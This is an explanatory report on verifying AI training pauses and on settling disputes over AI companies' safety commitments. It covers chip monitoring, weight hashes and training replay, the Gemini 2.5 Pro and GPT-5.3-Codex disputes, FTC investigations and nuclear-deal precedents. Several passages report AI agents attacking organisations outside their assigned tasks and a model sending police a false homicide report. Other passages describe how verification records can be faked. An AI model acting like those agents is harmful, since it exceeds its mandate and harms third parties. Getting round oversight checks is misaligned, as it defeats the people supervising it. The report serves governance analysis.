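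In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent approaches, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. They suggest not relying on chips alone. A separate device could be useful during a pause because training on many chips requires them to exchange updates to the weights. A company that had compromised the chips' own software would still have to deceive the device. Baker and colleagues caution that many of these technologies have not yet been built or thoroughly tested, and that they need protections against abuse. A government that could inspect every large computation could use that power against political opponents or rivals of companies it favours.

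### Re-running part of the training

A reviewer can check a declared training run by repeating part of it. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, together with the data, code and random choices used in between. After the run has finished, the reviewer picks one interval, repeats the calculations from the weights saved at its start, and compares the result with the next saved copy. Because the developer doesn't know which interval the reviewer will choose, it has to keep accurate records of all of them.

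Repeating 1% of the 14-day run in the earlier example would take 1,000 chips 14 days. A company that owns 100,000 chips could spare them. Confidentiality is a bigger problem, because the reviewer needs the weights, training data and code, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. The reviewer could work on an isolated computer inside the company and take out only a verdict, but both sides would have to trust that computer.

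Small numerical differences also make checking harder. Chips may add numbers in a different order each time, and after thousands of steps the results drift apart. The reviewer has to accept a result that is close enough, and a cheat can try to construct false records that fall within the margin. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia and colleagues, 2021) proposed this kind of check. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang and colleagues, 2023), by some of the same researchers, described ways to defeat it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presented stronger checks that caught all the attacks known at the time. The tests used language models far smaller than Astra.

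RL adds to the work because its data includes the model's own attempts and the responses of whatever software it used. If an agent searched the live internet during training, a reviewer could not reproduce the search results a month later. After the September pause, OpenAI said it would train frontier models "with no internet access", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI made the change for security, but it may also make training easier to reproduce, because a closed environment is easier to save and replay.

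Even a perfect replay proves only that the declared training happened as described. To confirm a pause in training, the reviewer has to check the work that the company says its chips did instead. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) presents a way to check whether a particular model produced a given answer, by comparing the answer with what a trusted copy would have written using the same random choices. A reviewer could apply it to a sample of the answers a company claims to have produced for customers. This would catch a company that had invented customer work to account for its chips, but not one that later trained on genuine answers, so the reviewer would still need evidence that the weights had not changed.

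### A pause that outsiders could check

The methods differ in how much they reveal and how soon anyone could use them.

| Method | What it can show | What the company has to reveal | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute accounting | Whether declared work explains the capacity of known chips | Number of chips and how it divides them between customers and research | Outsiders make rough estimates, but no developer is known to have opened full records for this purpose |
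| Hashes of weights | Whether two copies are identical | Almost nothing to the public, but the person checking needs access to the servers | The mathematics is in everyday use, and no published commitment is known to require it |
| Tamper-evident logs | Whether anyone changed a record later | Only hashes at first, and the relevant entries during a review | Deployed for web security, and proposed for AI commitments |
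| Checks built into chips | Which weights a chip held, and whether they changed | Records of all significant work on the chip, ideally in encrypted form | Attestation is deployed, and the history of weights is only a proposal |
| Re-running training | Whether a declared run happened as described | Weights, data and code, at least inside a secure room | Demonstrated on small models |

A company could make its next pause much easier to verify without waiting for new chips. On the first day, it would give an outside reviewer a list of the affected models, the hash of each model's current weights and an inventory of its clusters. It would then send the reviewer the latest hash of its training log every day. The reviewer would choose when to visit the data centres and check what a random sample of chips was running. When training restarted, the company would announce it the same day, and the reviewer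 would publish the pause's start and end dates and any exceptions.

Under this arrangement, an outsider would have known within a day that OpenAI had resumed training on 1 October. The company would have revealed nothing about how it trains its models, and the reviewer would have needed little more access than Anthropic and OpenAI have already pledged to embedded evaluators. The arrangement could still miss deliberate fraud on rented or unlisted chips, so it suits companies that want to demonstrate a pause more than governments that expect companies to cheat.

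A pause by several competitors would need stronger evidence, because each would lose ground if another secretly continued. Many Anthropic employees and some of its leaders signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called for greater coordination on the speed of AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies within hours, according to Fortune (2026), and some people in the industry credited it with the summer pauses. But OpenAI said it paused because of the Hugging Face attack and Astra's cyber capabilities. Start dates might have ruled out the letter as a cause by showing that the pauses began before it was published.

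Anthropic wants the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for slowing down together. "Lawful" probably refers to competition law, which rivals can break by agreeing to restrict their output. "Verifiable" is currently harder to achieve. Competitors could use hashes, logs and visits to confirm that a declared run had stopped. To confirm that no undeclared run had replaced it, they would need a reliable inventory of chips and evidence of what those chips were doing, and the tools for gathering that evidence at scale do not yet exist.

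## How disputes are raised and settled

People who think an AI company has broken a safety promise usually accuse it in public, and the company usually denies it. Neither the Seoul commitments nor the Accord appoints anyone to decide who is right. The two sides may disagree about what the promise means, what happened, whether the company validly changed the promise, or whether it was due yet. Each question needs its own kind of evidence. For example, even a complete set of logs can't show what an ambiguous promise means.

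| Question | Case | What would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What do the words mean? | Whether Google had to publish a safety report with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and whether OpenAI's safety framework required extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | A definition in the text, or a ruling from someone both sides accept |
| What happened? | Whether AI agents that attacked other organisations were following instructions | The instructions and complete logs |
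| Did the company validly change the promise? | Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause | Dated versions of the text, and a rule on who may amend it |
| Was the promise due? | Whether an "experimental" release counts as a release | A defined trigger and a deadline |

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Five months later, 60 UK parliamentarians from several parties accused its AI division, Google DeepMind, of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments in *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). The campaign group PauseAI addressed the letter to the division's chief executive, and it now has 63 signatories. The main dates are from TIME and PauseAI's background document, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

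| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 March | Google releases the model to the public as "experimental" | 0 |
| 3 April | Google's head of product for Gemini says this label is why there is no safety report | 9 |
| 16 April | Google publishes a model card, its usual form of safety report, with a brief section on safety tests | 22 |
| 28 April | Google adds a 17-page document that mentions "third-party external testers" without naming them | 34 |
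| 29 August | PauseAI publishes the letter, and TIME reports Google's reply | 157 |

In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to be open with the public about how they do so, and to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders take part. PauseAI argued that Google had broken the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks and "explicitly" broken the promise to explain the role of outsiders.

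PauseAI was right to make the first accusation more cautiously. Google said it had tested the model before release, and the Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing the results. Companies also only have to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", so Google could release the model before UK AISI saw it without clearly breaking the promise.

The second charge is stronger. In April, Google did not answer direct questions from Fortune about whether UK AISI had taken part. By late August, it had told TIME it had shared the model with UK AISI, but only after release, and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Leaving a direct question unanswered for months is hard to reconcile with a promise to explain, although the wording is loose enough that Google could argue it had promised a general account of its procedures and not a list of testers for every model.

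Google formally replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments". A spokesperson added that its models undergo rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) also quoted this statement. Someone who read only the statement would probably assume that UK AISI had tested the model before its public release.

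Critics had already invoked two other promises in the spring, the 2023 White House commitments and a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed that year. Under the G7 code, companies promise to "publicly report advanced AI systems' capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", as Fortune (2025) quoted it. Neither document specifies how many days companies have to report. Google's report came later than many people expected, but none of the three texts sets the deadline they expected.

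### OpenAI's safety framework and GPT-5.3-Codex

Disputes over wording matter more when a company's policy has legal force, as safety frameworks do under California's SB 53. The law also prohibits large developers from making misleading statements about whether they have followed their frameworks. Fortune (2026) put the revenue threshold for large developers at $500 million a year.

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, about a month after California's AI safety law took effect. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework. The Midas Project then alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework requires at that level, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI replied that it was "confident"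 in its compliance (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI argued that the framework requires these safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said the model had not shown such autonomy, and did not claim to have put the safeguards in place. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

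The dispute is therefore about both meaning and fact. If the safeguards were missing, there are four possible outcomes.

| What the framework requires | The model lacks long-range autonomy | The model has long-range autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards whenever cyber risk is high | Broken | Broken |
| Safeguards only when cyber risk is high and the model has long-range autonomy | Kept | Broken |

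OpenAI has to be right on both points. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". On autonomy, the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks on its own. That is some evidence against OpenAI, but a model can lead a ranking without reaching the framework's threshold. OpenAI's evidence is also incomplete. The company said it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment.

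Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. A safety framework is not a contract, so a California court might not apply that rule here, but the reason for it still holds. OpenAI wrote the framework, could have made it clear, and benefited from the narrower reading. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should at least have clarified the wording before releasing the model. This would have been easy, because SB 53 lets companies amend their frameworks.

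Under the law, California's attorney general can seek fines that could run into millions of dollars, but his office would not say whether it was investigating. A secret investigation may eventually produce a ruling, but meanwhile other companies don't know how to read similar clauses in their own frameworks.

Companies may also make vaguer promises when those promises are legally enforceable. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53 as requiring little more than that a company choose its own voluntary plan and be honest about it. A company that fears a fine can write a plan with fewer specific duties. To prevent that, the law would have to specify what a plan must contain. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, called in August 2026 for the law to go further.

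### Conflicting accounts of what agents did

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency. In September 2026, he told Reuters that reviews of the logs from recent incidents involving AI agents showed that the systems had followed instructions and had not acted on their own (Infobae, *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad*, 2026).

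METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack knew the attack was outside their assigned tasks, which complicates that account. The account and the finding could both be partly true, depending on whether "instructions" means the general goal of completing a cybersecurity test or the particular targets.

The distinction affects who is responsible and what needs fixing. If a company's staff told an agent to attack a real system, the staff and their instructions are mainly at fault. If the agent chose the target itself, the company's controls failed to contain it. OpenAI could narrow the disagreement by publishing the test instructions, with any dangerous technical details removed. Readers could then compare the instructions with the extracts METR published from the agents' reasoning.

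Some factual disputes can be settled with much less evidence. In the Gemini case, a record of the date UK AISI received the model would have been enough to answer the journalists' question.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a pledge to pause development if the company did not have adequate safeguards. A rewritten version without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

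This condition exists because, if a careful developer stops alone, less careful developers can continue and overtake it. The public may then be no safer, and the careful developer has less influence over how the technology develops. Critics can answer that a pledge to pause is useful mainly when a developer has a strong incentive to continue, and a close competitor creates that incentive. Transformer's headline on the change was "The end of voluntary pauses".

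Anthropic wrote the policy and could validly change it, whether or not the change was wise. Its conduct before 24 February should therefore be judged against the old version, and its later conduct against the new one. For example, if the company had continued training a model in January without adequate safeguards, the February revision would not excuse it.

At the AI Seoul Summit, Anthropic and the other signatories told governments that they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Anthropic can't cancel that promise by editing its own policy. But the signatories set the thresholds themselves, so a company could raise one and claim that it still complies. Governments could prevent this by requiring companies to apply the old threshold to any model already in training.

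SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Outsiders can then compare the versions and judge the explanation. But for up to 30 days, they may be judging the company by a version it no longer follows. A company could avoid this by publishing every change before it takes effect.

### Experimental releases and missing deadlines

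In April 2025, Google said that the safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro was not due yet. Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that experimental releases let the company collect feedback from a limited rollout, and that it would publish a model card when the finished product launched. But days earlier, Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

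The parliamentarians argued that a model has been deployed "in every meaningful sense" once anyone on the internet can use it, and that is what the word ordinarily means. Labelling a model experimental prepares users for faults but does not reduce the number of people who could misuse it. Google did publish the card on the day it moved the model to "preview", the next stage, rather than waiting for the finished version.

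The Seoul text requires companies to assess risks before deployment but not to publish the assessment by then, so winning the argument about deployment would not have proved that the report was late. The parliamentarians therefore asked Google for a definition of deployment and a timetable for future reports, both of which are necessary.

Google was not the only company to release a product before its safety report. If a report has no deadline, a company can always describe a missing one as forthcoming. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after releasing the tool, as long as Google took to publish its first card. It published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's other systems performed better on many tests. When the letter appeared, xAI had not published a report on Grok 4, which it had released in July.

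### Letters, hearings, contracts and withdrawal

A public letter takes little effort, and anyone can write one. The letter to Google probably prompted one useful disclosure. Google had failed to answer earlier questions from the press, but after the letter it told TIME when UK AISI had received the model. Google had no duty to reply, however, or to accept the three demands. PauseAI also had to choose a target. Its UK director told TIME that the group was concerned about apparent violations by other companies too, but focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London.

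A legislative hearing adds public questioning of named executives, and some legislatures can also compel witnesses and documents. At the Australian hearing on the Medicare breach, OpenAI conceded that the agency might never have discovered the intrusion by itself. A hearing can establish useful facts like this without ending in a verdict. But politicians choose the witnesses and the subject, and they may care more about a good exchange on television than about whether a company met a particular clause.

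Governments have more power over companies that want to sell to them. An agency could make a voluntary promise binding for a sale by writing it into the contract, for example by requiring a safety report before it pays for a new model. US agencies can also usually end a contract when it suits them, even if the supplier has not broken it. This threat is weak if the agency depends on the model, and it does not affect a company with few government customers. An agency could also drop a supplier for political reasons and use a safety promise as the excuse.

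Withdrawal works well as a response only when the parties' promises depend on each other. If three companies agree to pause training and one secretly continues, the others can resume, which removes the cheat's advantage. But if a company breaks a promise to let outsiders test its models, the public gains nothing when its rivals cancel their own tests. A company accused of a breach could also withdraw to end the argument about its future conduct. Leaving the Accord carries no legal penalty, although a company that left soon after a complaint would invite suspicion.

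### When a broken promise is deceptive

A promise with no legal force of its own can still lead to a lawsuit if a company uses it to mislead customers. For example, a developer might tell hospitals that an independent auditor checks its safety controls every quarter when no auditor has visited for a year. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, and the FTC has used the same test for deception since 1983.

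| What the FTC has to show | In the example |
| --- | --- |
| A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead | The developer describes audits that are not happening |
| Customers who interpret it reasonably would be misled | A hospital would take "every quarter" literally |
| The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect customers' choices | Hospitals prefer suppliers whose controls someone has checked |

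The FTC has to identify a statement that customers could take as a fact. A claim of quarterly audits qualifies, but "we take safety seriously" probably does not, and "robust internal controls" may not. The FTC does not have to prove that the developer intended to deceive anyone or that a hospital lost money.

Promises about the future are harder to challenge. If a company says in September that it will hire an auditor by December and then fails to, it may have meant what it said. The FTC would have a better case if the company never planned to hire one, or if it continued to advertise the commitment after missing the date.

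The audience for a promise also matters. The companies that signed the Accord made their promises alongside the president, and an ordinary customer may never have heard of those promises. A company makes the FTC's task easier if it repeats the promise on a sales page or in a contract proposal. Repeating it to investors carries a similar risk. Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and US securities law makes companies liable for important false statements in the documents they file for such a sale.

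Changing a promise can be a violation too. In 2004 the FTC accused Gateway Learning, which sold reading lessons for children, of collecting customers' data under a promise not to share it, then rewriting its privacy policy and renting the data out. The company settled. By analogy, an AI developer could change its safety policy for future customers, but it would face greater legal risk if it used one policy to sell a year's subscription and weakened that policy a month later.

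The FTC can also act against unfair practices when a company has made no promise. It must show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits elsewhere. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* noted that the agency has acted against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to secure consumers' data. An AI company might argue that consumer protection does not cover an organisation its agents hacked, because that organisation was not its customer.

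When a company first makes a deceptive statement, the FTC usually obtains an order specifying what the company must stop doing. It can seek large fines if the company violates the order. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. Deception law can therefore turn a vague promise into a precise, binding one, but the process may take years.

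Only the FTC can enforce section 5, but states have their own consumer protection laws. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs has sued OpenAI under its state's law and wants to hold Altman personally liable. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They allege that it misled users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety. Their suit concerns OpenAI's statements to users, not its promises to governments, but a win would show that courts are willing to test an AI company's safety claims against its conduct.

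A private lawsuit in Hawaii relies more directly on voluntary pledges. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the plaintiff asks for a pause on OpenAI's products in the state until the company implements safety measures it has itself called necessary. One is a "previous commitment to allocate 20 percent of resources to alignment and safety research". OpenAI's 2023 pledge was narrower. The company promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. A court willing to enforce the pledge would first have to decide which version to use.

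### The FTC's investigation

An FTC official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigation concerns alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, cited reports that it had been under way for months, while the newsletter AI Central reported that it had been under way for weeks.

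On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that they cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC could use the incident records to check whether what the companies told customers about safety in their marketing was true. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

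The agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the day the company presented its share sale to investors. In its filing for the sale, Anthropic had warned that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, wrote that the demand appeared to confirm this warning. But the FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received demands, without naming them, so outsiders can't tell whether the agency is treating Anthropic differently. Infobae reported that, by 4 November, the FTC had not announced any enforcement action or given a date for the testimony.

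#### Whether the investigation reaches METR

METR is part of the FTC's investigation, but no public report confirms that it has received a demand. A senior FTC official told Reuters that the inquiry covered the whole industry, including METR. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) described a "prominent safety watchdog" as one of the inquiry's subjects. The October document demands went only to Anthropic and OpenAI. Curi's source said demands to third-party AI organisations would follow, and AI Central reported that the FTC planned to seek documents and testimony from METR.

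The FTC might want METR as a witness, since METR's private report on the Hugging Face attack contains extracts that OpenAI did not let it publish. The FTC could compel METR to produce those extracts despite a confidentiality agreement and check whether the redactions removed anything important. Or it might suspect METR itself of misleading the public, although no report describes such an allegation.

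Even a request for evidence could discourage outside evaluations. A company that invites evaluators creates records that a regulator can later demand, and a small nonprofit may struggle to pay lawyers to answer a 50-page request. The FTC could reduce this risk by saying publicly whether it regards METR as a witness or a suspect. It could also limit its first request to the private report and the material METR used to write it.

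#### What the investigation can decide

The FTC will not necessarily rule on any voluntary commitment. A company could break its Seoul promises without deceiving a customer, and a finding that its advertisements were misleading would not show that it had broken those promises. The agency can also close an investigation without publishing what it found.

Ferguson's other job makes it harder for companies to know what they can safely disclose. He co-chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which in October announced an industry-wide requirement to notify the government of incidents immediately and fix them. Anthropic had recently disclosed that one of its models sent a false report of a homicide to the Philadelphia police. A company that promptly notifies the task force is therefore also informing the head of an agency that is investigating it. The White House could specify whether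 the FTC may use such notices as evidence, and promise to treat companies that report on time more leniently.

### Competition law and joint promises

Competition law creates a different problem for companies that try to keep safety promises jointly. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. A company is free to delay a model on its own, but if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to delay their next models by six months, customers would have less choice and the companies could face less pressure to cut prices.

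A concern for safety does not by itself make such an agreement legal. In 1978 an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the US Supreme Court by arguing that engineers who competed on price would do dangerously poor work. The court rejected this defence because it amounted to arguing that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow a dangerous race would face a similar objection, although they could try to show that their agreement improved products and did not merely suppress competition. Trump's signature on the Accord would not protect them, because informal encouragement from officials does not exempt an agreement from the Sherman Act.

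A joint promise can also hold safety back. In 1969 the US government sued the large carmakers for allegedly agreeing not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The companies had presented their arrangement as cooperative research, and they settled the case without a trial. AI companies could similarly agree on a weak safety standard and promise not to exceed it.

Most of the cooperation in the Accord looks much safer legally than a joint pause. Companies can discuss how to test a model or what qualifications an auditor needs without discussing prices or launch dates. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to violate competition law if the sharing was properly designed. Companies that want to go further can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan, or ask Congress for an exemption.

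Verification can create legal risk, because records of computing use and training schedules reveal a company's plans to its competitors. An independent reviewer could collect the records from each company separately and tell the others only whether that company had kept the agreement. This would protect commercial secrets but would not make an illegal agreement legal.

Some critics object more broadly that large companies support safety rules because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. According to AI Central, Ferguson has described the laboratories' safety campaign as a moat that locks out competitors. An expert made a similar point to Fortune about OpenAI's call for a stronger California law. This objection is a good reason to check what a proposed rule would cost a small developer, but it usually doesn't justify a lawsuit, since US competition law generally protects companies that ask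 the government for rules, even ones that would hurt their rivals.

### A fact-finder, a deadline and a remedy

None of these routes is designed to decide whether a company kept a voluntary promise. The parties could write a procedure for deciding this into the commitment itself, which would have made a difference in the Gemini dispute.

| What is missing | What happened in the Gemini dispute | A possible rule |
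| --- | --- | --- |
| An agreed fact-finder | Journalists had to find out when UK AISI received the model | The parties name a panel in advance and give it access to dated records |
| A deadline for reply | The public learned of UK AISI's role 157 days after the release | The company answers a written complaint within 14 days, and the panel reports within another 30 |
| A defined remedy | Google decided for itself what to publish and when | The company publishes any missing report within seven days, and the panel publishes its finding |

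If someone had complained on the day of the release, the panel would have reported by 8 May 2025. It could have found that UK AISI got the model late, that the text set no deadline for the safety report, and that Google owed the public an explanation of who had tested the model. Arms control agreements sometimes give similar work to a joint commission of the parties.

UK AISI would have been a poor choice to decide this case, because its own access was part of the dispute. Each side could instead choose one member of a three-person panel, and those two could choose the third. The panel could discourage frivolous complaints by requiring complainants to identify a clause, the act they believe breached it, and some evidence. It could examine confidential records without publishing them.

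Companies would worry about a panel that invented stricter duties after the fact. If a clause has two reasonable meanings, the panel should choose one for future cases and not declare a company in breach for following the other. Under that rule, a panel that found OpenAI's framework ambiguous would have told the company what to do for its next model, but would not have declared it in breach over GPT-5.3-Codex unless the model turned out to have long-range autonomy.

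The remedy should also be modest, limited to publishing the finding. If the other signatories agreed to stop doing business with a company that broke its promise, they could violate competition law. Publication carries much less risk and would give customers, investors and the FTC a reasoned account to use in their own decisions. The Accord's signatories are due to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and each could include a complaints procedure in its own without waiting for the others.

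## What earlier interim agreements and voluntary programmes show

Governments and companies made promises without legal force long before frontier AI models existed, and some of these are well documented. In 2014, Iran limited its nuclear work under an interim deal while inspectors checked its compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union observed most of an arms treaty that never entered into force. Researchers have compared American chemical companies that joined voluntary programmes with those that did not.

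### The interim deal with Iran

In November 2013 Iran and the E3+3 (Britain, France and Germany, plus China, Russia and the United States) agreed to limit parts of Iran's nuclear programme for six months while they negotiated a longer settlement. Their *Joint Plan of Action* (2013) describes the steps on both sides as "voluntary measures".

The other governments worried most about enriched uranium. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 from under 1% in natural uranium to about 5% in fuel for most power stations and about 90% in a weapon. Iran had a stock enriched to 20%, and reaching 20% takes most of the work needed to reach 90%.

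Iran's promise about this stock includes all six things a checkable promise needs. The November document gave the quantities, and a January 2014 implementation agreement added the dates. *White House* (2014), a page from the US Institute of Peace, reproduces the American summary of the January agreement.

| The promise must state | Iran's promise about its 20% uranium |
| --- | --- |
| Who acts | Iran |
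| What they do | Dilute half of the stock to 5% or less, and convert the rest to an oxide that centrifuges cannot enrich |
| Which material | All the 20% uranium that Iran held as a gas compound |
| By when | Three months for the dilution, six for the conversion |
| What evidence they produce | Access for inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog |
| Who receives it | A joint commission of the parties, which gets monthly updates from the IAEA |

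Iran also agreed not to enrich uranium above 5%, open new enrichment sites or fuel its reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium. Inspectors had been visiting the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow every few weeks. The deal let them visit daily to review surveillance recordings.

In a joint letter, both sides had asked the IAEA to do this work (IAEA, 2014), so Iran could not easily dismiss the inspectors as its opponents' choice. The agency established the facts and left governments to decide how to respond. On the morning of 20 January 2014, it reported on Iran's first steps. The United States and the EU reviewed the report and began easing sanctions the same day, according to the American statement in Iran Watch's *Implementation of the Joint Plan of Action* (2014).

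As part of Iran's reward, the six powers and the EU agreed to help it gain access to $4.2 billion of its own frozen money in eight payments between 1 February and 20 July. One payment of $450 million depended on the IAEA confirming that Iran had diluted half of the uranium due for dilution, and another $450 million depended on confirmation that it had diluted the rest. The last payment, $550 million, came on the final day and required confirmation that Iran had kept every commitment. After the fifth payment, in mid-April, Iran could still have lost the remaining $1.65 billion.

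Both sides did what the deal required. By July the IAEA had confirmed that Iran had diluted or converted all 209.1 kg of the 20% uranium gas, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran eliminates 20% enriched uranium inventory* (2014). The US government also concluded that Iran had carried out its commitments, according to Iran Watch's *Summary of Understandings Related to the Implementation and Extension* (2014). American officials had an interest in calling their own deal a success, but the IAEA had weighed the uranium itself. The parties extended the arrangement several times, the Arms Control Association notes, and in November 2014 Secretary of State John Kerry said that both sides had kept their promises.

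#### An implementation text that the public could not read

The governments published the November document but at first withheld the January text on how to implement it. The Los Angeles Times' *New Iran agreement includes secret side deal, Tehran official says* (2014) reported that Iran's chief negotiator, Abbas Araqchi, then told an Iranian news agency that important details were in a 30-page "nonpaper", an informal side text that governments need not disclose. In the same article, a State Department spokeswoman denied there was any secret agreement and said the documents were technical plans submitted to the IAEA.

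Three days later the White House published its summary. The White House showed the full text only to some lawmakers and their aides, according to The Express Tribune's *White House to release Iran implementation agreement* (2014).

Meanwhile, the two sides described the text differently. Araqchi said the joint commission could decide disputes, while American officials called it a forum for discussion. Under the summary, the commission refers any decisions to senior officials in each government, which supports the American account. On research, American officials said Iran could continue existing projects but not start new ones, while Araqchi said research would expand.

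The disagreement over research returned in November 2014, when Iran fed uranium gas into the IR-5, an advanced centrifuge, for the first time. The deal let Iran continue its "current enrichment R&D practices", and people disagreed about whether these included a first test of the IR-5. According to the Belfer Center's *Belfer Iran Brief*, the Arms Control Association saw no breach because nobody had withdrawn enriched uranium from the centrifuge. Iran also denied a breach. A month later, Albright and Stricker (2014) wrote in *Update on IR-5 Centrifuge Issue* that "no definitive answer has emerged".

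The governments settled the matter much faster than the commentators did. Washington raised it with Tehran, which agreed within days to stop feeding the IR-5 centrifuge, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Note on Iran's IR-5 Centrifuge Feeding*. The two governments did this without agreeing on what the clause meant. Outsiders had noticed the test only because the IAEA reported such details, and they could not check the clause against the fuller text.

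The partial secrecy of the 2014 agreement was more useful than that of the White House's AI framework. A summary published within four days set out the limits, dates, payments and inspectors' duties, and some lawmakers could read the rest.

### The Lausanne announcement and the final text

Negotiators reached the outline of a longer deal at Lausanne, Switzerland, on 2 April 2015. The EU's foreign policy chief and Iran's foreign minister announced it in the short *Joint Statement by EU High Representative Federica Mogherini and Iranian Foreign Minister* (Mogherini and Zarif, 2015), which gave no centrifuge numbers or durations. A White House fact sheet published the same day, *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, gave dozens of such figures. The final text followed on 14 July and appears in USIP's *2015 Final Nuclear Deal* (2015).

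| Subject | Joint statement, April | US fact sheet, April | Final text, July |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centrifuges | Capacity limited "for specified durations" | 6,104 installed, of which 5,060 enrich uranium for ten years | 5,060 at Natanz for ten years, and 1,044 at Fordow that do not enrich uranium |
| Stock of enriched uranium | Limited | 300 kg at 3.67% for 15 years | The same |
| Advanced centrifuges | Research on an agreed scope and schedule | Limited research, and no production of enriched uranium for at least ten years | Research with uranium in four advanced types, without accumulating enriched uranium |
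| Undeclared sites | Enhanced access "through agreed procedures" | Access to suspicious sites "anywhere in the country" | A procedure of up to 24 days after a request for access |
| Sanctions | The EU ends its sanctions and the US stops applying its own when the IAEA verifies Iran's key steps | "Suspended" after verification, and restored if Iran fails "at any time" | As in the joint statement, with UN sanctions returning only after a dispute procedure |

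Iranian officials objected at once. Foreign Minister Javad Zarif said the Americans "put what they wanted in the fact sheet", according to RFE/RL (2015). Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said in a speech that the fact sheet was "wrong on most of the issues", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Khamenei*.

Iran also issued its own account. According to the Belfer Center's *Translation of Iranian Fact Sheet on the Nuclear Negotiations*, it described the package as not legally binding, promised that all sanctions would end immediately, and declared that Iran would not stop, shut down or suspend any nuclear facility.

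The July text shows that Khamenei was wrong about the numbers. Its 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz and 1,044 at Fordow add up to the 6,104 in the American fact sheet, and its limits on uranium match the fact sheet's.

The Iranians had a better case on the wording about sanctions. Rome's *Comparing US and Iranian Positions on Nuclear Framework* records that Araqchi called the word "suspension" a mistake. In the final text, the EU would "terminate" its measures and the United States would "cease the application" of its own, which it could resume more easily. But Iran's promise of immediate relief was also misleading, because relief had to wait until inspectors verified its main nuclear steps.

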